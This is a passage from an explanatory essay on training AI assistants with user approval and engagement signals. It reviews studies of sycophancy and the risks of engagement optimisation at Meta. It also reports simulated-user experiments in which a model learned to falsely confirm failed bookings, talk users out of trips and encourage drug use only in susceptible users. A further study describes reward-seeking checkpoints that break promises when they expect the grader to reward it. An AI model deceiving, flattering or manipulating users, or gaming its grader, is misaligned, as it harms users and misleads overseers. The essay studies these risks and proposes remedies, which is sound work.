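The team therefore uses these models only as extra scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. This is safer because selection can only choose among responses that the candidate models generated. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain an unwanted goodbye and the team picks the best of eight. Even if the ranking always prefers a goodbye, the team would pick one at most 8% of the time, because the other 92% of groups don't contain one. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and could make nearly every response a goodbye.

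The protection weakens if the bias carries over from one cycle to the next. A new model that has learned to say goodbye in 8% of its responses would produce at least one goodbye in almost half of all groups of eight responses. So the annotators' reward model still needs more weight than the user signals, and the team has to watch for habits that grow from version to version.

### Whether engagement is a benefit

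The record shows that Meta got better at increasing engagement. Nie and colleagues write that their main focus is engagement rather than usefulness, though they also describe the product's purpose as providing social value to users. None of the results they tabulate for the fifteen versions measures whether users were better off, for example whether they felt less lonely, slept well or were glad of the time they spent. The "positive sentiment" measure, which rose from 47% to 63% between V1 and V8, describes the tone of the model's responses, not the mood of users.

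Their safeguards mainly target harmful content. Automatic classifiers check characters when people create or change them, and the system rejects any character that fails a required rule. Staff review uncertain cases. During chats, the system blocks unsafe messages from either side. A new model must pass automatic tests and withstand testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Nie and colleagues describe no check for people who use the characters too much or come to depend on them.

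Meta has faced particular criticism over its safeguards for children. Fortune (2025) reported that internal documents obtained by Reuters appeared to allow its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. It also announced controls that let parents block AI characters. *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the company then suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. In August 2026 Meta stopped users of all ages from creating or editing characters in AI Studio, though existing ones remain active.

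Some of the engagement probably reflected better service. People have good reason to return to a character that answers in their own language, stays in its role and doesn't refuse harmless requests. But engagement can also rise for reasons that don't help users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 37% of cases the app answered with a manipulative message, such as a guilt appeal or a hint at something the user would miss. In experiments, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because people felt angry or curious, not because they enjoyed the conversation. Meta's characters weren't among the apps tested, but the extra messages users sent would count as a success on Meta's depth measure.

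A week may also be too short to see how people come to feel about a character. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a randomised trial with the same Llama model that Meta started from. They adjusted how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the more distant ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. If the gap shrank steadily, it would still have been about 9.5 points after five sessions, so a seven-day test would have missed most of the decline.

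Over the same month, people who had the relationship-seeking versions became more attached to them and more interested in future AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better than that of the other group. Kirk and colleagues deliberately changed the model's behaviour, whereas Nie and colleagues don't report whether training for engagement made Meta's characters more relationship-seeking. The trial therefore shows that engagement with this model can increase without an improvement in well-being, but it doesn't show that this happened at Meta.

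Evidence from longer use is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a similar product from another company, twice, about a year apart. People who used it more intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued heavy use was associated with slightly lower well-being and less time with other people. The study can't show which caused which, since unhappy people may turn to chatbots. Also, only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue against making engagement the main goal of such products. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe an "engagement–wellbeing paradox" in which companies market these products as a source of connection but design some of them to deepen dependence.

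Meta is well placed to find out whether this applies to its own characters. It already runs randomised tests, so it could keep a holdout group for several months and ask both groups the same questions about loneliness and mood. Detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 replies from each group, which should be feasible for a product with millions of users.

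## When training on approval misleads or changes the users

Approval, like engagement, can increase without the model helping anyone. The model can flatter people, hide failures they can't check for, treat easily persuaded users differently, or gradually change what users want. Researchers have tested flattery on real people, but the evidence on hiding failures and singling out easily persuaded users comes mostly from simulations.

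### How flattery earns approval

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. They instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the affirming version were more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

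*Science* published an expanded version in March 2026, with 2,405 participants across three experiments. In the added experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) told some people that a reply came from a human and others that the same reply came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much, so labelling the source is unlikely to protect users.

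Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming model with a disapproving one, so the disapproval may explain part of the difference. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral model in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one felt better after conversations and found them more helpful, but were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

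That difference is small, and the participants didn't spend less time with others. Still, a developer who collected ratings after each conversation would have recorded only the benefits. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Ratings from a live product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, or make moral judgements and personal decisions on the user's behalf. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written and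 later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The analysis mostly measures risk, not actual harm, and the people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It too sometimes scored the riskier response higher, so adding a general reward for quality may not cancel out the bias in user ratings.

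None of these studies trained a model on the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence that preference training increases sycophancy is observational and doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

### What models learned from simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested training on user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its responses. After each round, they trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and used the new version in the next round.

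In one setting, users asked the model to book travel, but the booking software always returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to react badly when the model admitted the error. Over several rounds, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.

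At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the drug-use setting susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The model learned to encourage drug use in the susceptible 2% and still gave the others appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using descriptions of the users' character, but the result didn't depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible.

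An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose users approve of each kind of answer at these rates:

| | Sound advice | Harmful encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users (2%) | 30% | 90% |
| Other users (98%) | 80% | 20% |

Giving everyone sound advice earns 79.0% approval, and encouraging everyone earns 21.4%. Encouraging only the susceptible 2% of users and giving the rest sound advice earns 80.2%, the highest of the three. The other 98% don't protect the susceptible users, because their ratings only affect how the model treats people like themselves. In an A/B test, the gain of 1.2 percentage points over sound advice for everyone would look like a small, ordinary improvement.

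Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when standard safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell little. The model did better on safety tests, however, so the tests made it look safer than it was.
- **Filtering with a judge.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it considered harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying to discouraging people from booking, which the judge was less likely to notice.

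Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from those of the original model.

The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. They acknowledge that one setting, in which users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the model more highly, was unrealistic. The models they tested were also small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion weights.

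A follow-up suggests that larger models won't reliably avoid the problem. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights in three settings adapted from the 2024 study. Larger models exploited susceptible users less when acting as therapists (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Most safety benchmarks didn't predict which models would become harmful, though a sycophancy test did in the general-advice setting.

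Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model's earlier safety training offers some protection when it learns only from its own responses, because it rarely produces harmful ones. The 2024 method weakened this protection by picking the 10 best-rated conversations out of 160, so even a rare harmful response could enter training. These users were simulated too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but that there is limited evidence on how much AI's ability to manipulate will grow.

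### Retraining on users the model has changed

The simulated users had fixed tastes, but real users may come to want what a model gives them. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that alter the data they are later trained on. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so it charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

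Let $\theta$ be the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ the data that people generate when the developer releases a model with those settings. The developer retrains by choosing the settings with the lowest average error, or loss $\ell$, on the data $Z$ from the previous release:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

A *stable point* is a setting that retraining no longer changes.

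Suppose $\theta$ is how much praise an assistant gives. People who have never used it prefer a level of 1, but they get used to whatever they receive, so their average preference becomes $1 + 0.5\,\theta$. The developer measures this preference before each release and matches it:

| Release | Praise given | Preference afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.875 |

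The level of praise settles at 2, because $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Each release correctly follows the latest data, yet the assistant ends up giving twice as much praise as people wanted before they used it. A short A/B test would support staying at 2, since by then users would find a level of 1 cold.

If $\theta$ measured how much technical detail the assistant gives, the rise from 1 to 2 might mean that users had learned something, but with praise it may mean only that they had become harder to please. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so it doesn't establish whether 2 is a good level, and the developer needs other evidence of what benefits users.

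Retraining doesn't always converge. If preferences were $1 + 1.1\,\theta$, successive rounds of retraining would move the level from 0 to 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, and it would keep rising. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function meets certain conditions and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a similar result for generative models trained on their own output, which converge if that output makes up a small enough share of the training data.

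Even the setting with the lowest possible error can be bad for people. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias shifts toward whatever the model predicts. With one choice of numbers, the coin would land heads 60% of the time if left alone. Retraining settles on a prediction of 63.3%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But predicting 70% gives a lower average error, even though the coin then lands heads only 65% of the time. The exaggerated prediction lowers the error because it makes the coin less random and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a developer who wants satisfaction to be predictable could succeed by making users more alike.

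It isn't yet clear how strongly assistants change preferences. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, even though it didn't change or remember earlier conversations. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models lost much of their extra appeal while people's attachment to them grew. If people tire of praise, the 0.5 in the formula could be negative. At −0.5, retraining would settle at about 0.67, below the original preference. Neither team retrained its models on the changed users.

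### Models that side with their grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its answers) rewards, and then do it even when users want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what users want, so they changed what models believed about the grader and the users.

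The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewards compact loops in code and that users prefer longer ones. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses compact loops more often than the second, the model is following the grader's stated preference over the users'.

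The researchers tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader over users more often, and also with the grader over OpenAI's leadership. Their choices between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives figures for an honesty test in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as wanting opposite things.

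| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. If the same is true of a released model, a good score on an honesty test may mean only that the model predicted that the test would reward honesty.

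The study doesn't directly test training on live feedback. Its documents described an automatic code grader and a group of "users" who didn't rate answers. When a developer trains on thumbs-up ratings, users are part of the grader, so the conflict is between what they approve of and what serves them. A reward-seeking model might pursue users' approval at their expense, which would fit the results from simulated users, but testing this would require repeating the measurement on a model trained on live ratings. The evidence of an increase also comes from a single training run, and the increase was weaker on some tests.

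### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about live training at Cursor. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and notice when it isn't done, so "each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report".

The argument is strongest for coding tools, because a programmer whose program crashes usually complains at once. But even at Cursor, the report didn't necessarily come from users, since staff caught Composer's needless questions by monitoring how often it edited code. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but Composer's hacks show that Cursor's reward didn't fully capture what users wanted.

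The argument becomes weaker as the harm becomes harder to see or more pleasant:

| What the model does | What the user notices | Likely feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that crashes | An error within minutes | A complaint |
| Writes code with a security flaw | Nothing, perhaps for months | The code is kept |
| Falsely confirms a booking | Nothing until the trip | A thumbs-up |
| Talks the user out of a booking | Apparently sensible advice | A thumbs-up or nothing |
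| Flatters the user | A pleasant conversation | A thumbs-up |

Users can expose cheating by lowering the reward or by alerting staff. Lowering the reward works only if most users notice the cheating before they rate. Suppose 20% of users approve when the assistant admits that a booking failed. If it lies, 90% of users who haven't discovered the lie when they rate approve of the response, and none of the others do. Lying then earns more approval than admitting the failure unless at least 78% of users discover the lie before they rate.

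Alerting staff takes far fewer people. If 10,000 bookings fail in a month and only 1% of the customers complain, staff still receive 100 complaints, enough to find the fault. Cursor's argument is therefore a better reason to read complaints than to trust the reward. Even reading complaints may not catch flattery. The users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o in its A/B test seemed to like it, and Meta's users gave hearts to the messages that taught its assistant to say goodbye too often.

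### Remedies

**Delayed ratings** help when users later learn whether the assistant was right. A travel assistant could ask for a rating after the trip, when a customer who received a false confirmation will know it was false. A delayed rating would also have recorded the regret of people who sent messages Claude had written. Delayed ratings work less well for flattery, because a user the assistant has convinced may still be convinced a month later. Cheng and colleagues found that people often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair".

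People may also fail to connect a harm with its cause. The participants who became less satisfied with their social lives had no reason to blame the chatbot. Surveying a holdout group about their lives, as Meta could do for its characters, would reveal such effects even if users didn't notice the connection.

**Outcome measures** are the best remedy for hidden failures. If the reward depends on the airline's record of the booking, a false confirmation gets no reward. The developer should divide completed bookings by the number of people who asked for one, so that talking customers out of their trips lowers the score. Personal advice seldom has such a record, since nobody can look up whether a user was right to end a friendship.

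Expert audits can cover some of these cases, but random samples are a poor way to find targeted harm. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 500 answers will include only about ten given to them. Auditors can instead write pairs of conversations that differ only in what they reveal about the user, such as whether the person seems lonely or easily led, and check whether any change in the advice is justified. They should base the pairs on the kinds of conversation used in training, since general benchmarks missed the problem in the 2024 experiment.

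Reading a model's answers also can't establish how they affect people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the US, the UK and India. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Some of the decisions had real stakes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits for sycophancy before release. An audit would be more credible if done by people outside the team that benefits from higher approval, but they would have to repeat it to catch habits the model acquires in later rounds of the loop.

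**Limiting the weight of approval** is the easiest remedy, but a limit that works on average can fail for susceptible users. Suppose the reward is quality plus $w$ times approval. Flattery lowers an answer's quality score by 0.1 and raises approval by 0.2 among most users, but by 0.5 among susceptible ones. Training then favours flattery for most users only when $w$ is above 0.5, but for susceptible users whenever $w$ is above 0.2. A developer who chose 0.3 based only on averages would still train the model to flatter the people most likely to be harmed. Testing the limit separately on those users is safer.

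A developer can also limit how far preferences drift by giving weight to people the assistant hasn't yet influenced. In the praise example, suppose half the weight goes to new users, who still prefer a level of 1, and half to existing users. Each release then sets the level to

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.5\,\theta) = 1 + 0.25\,\theta$$

and retraining settles at about 1.33 instead of 2. This works less well if new users arrive with tastes already shaped by other assistants.
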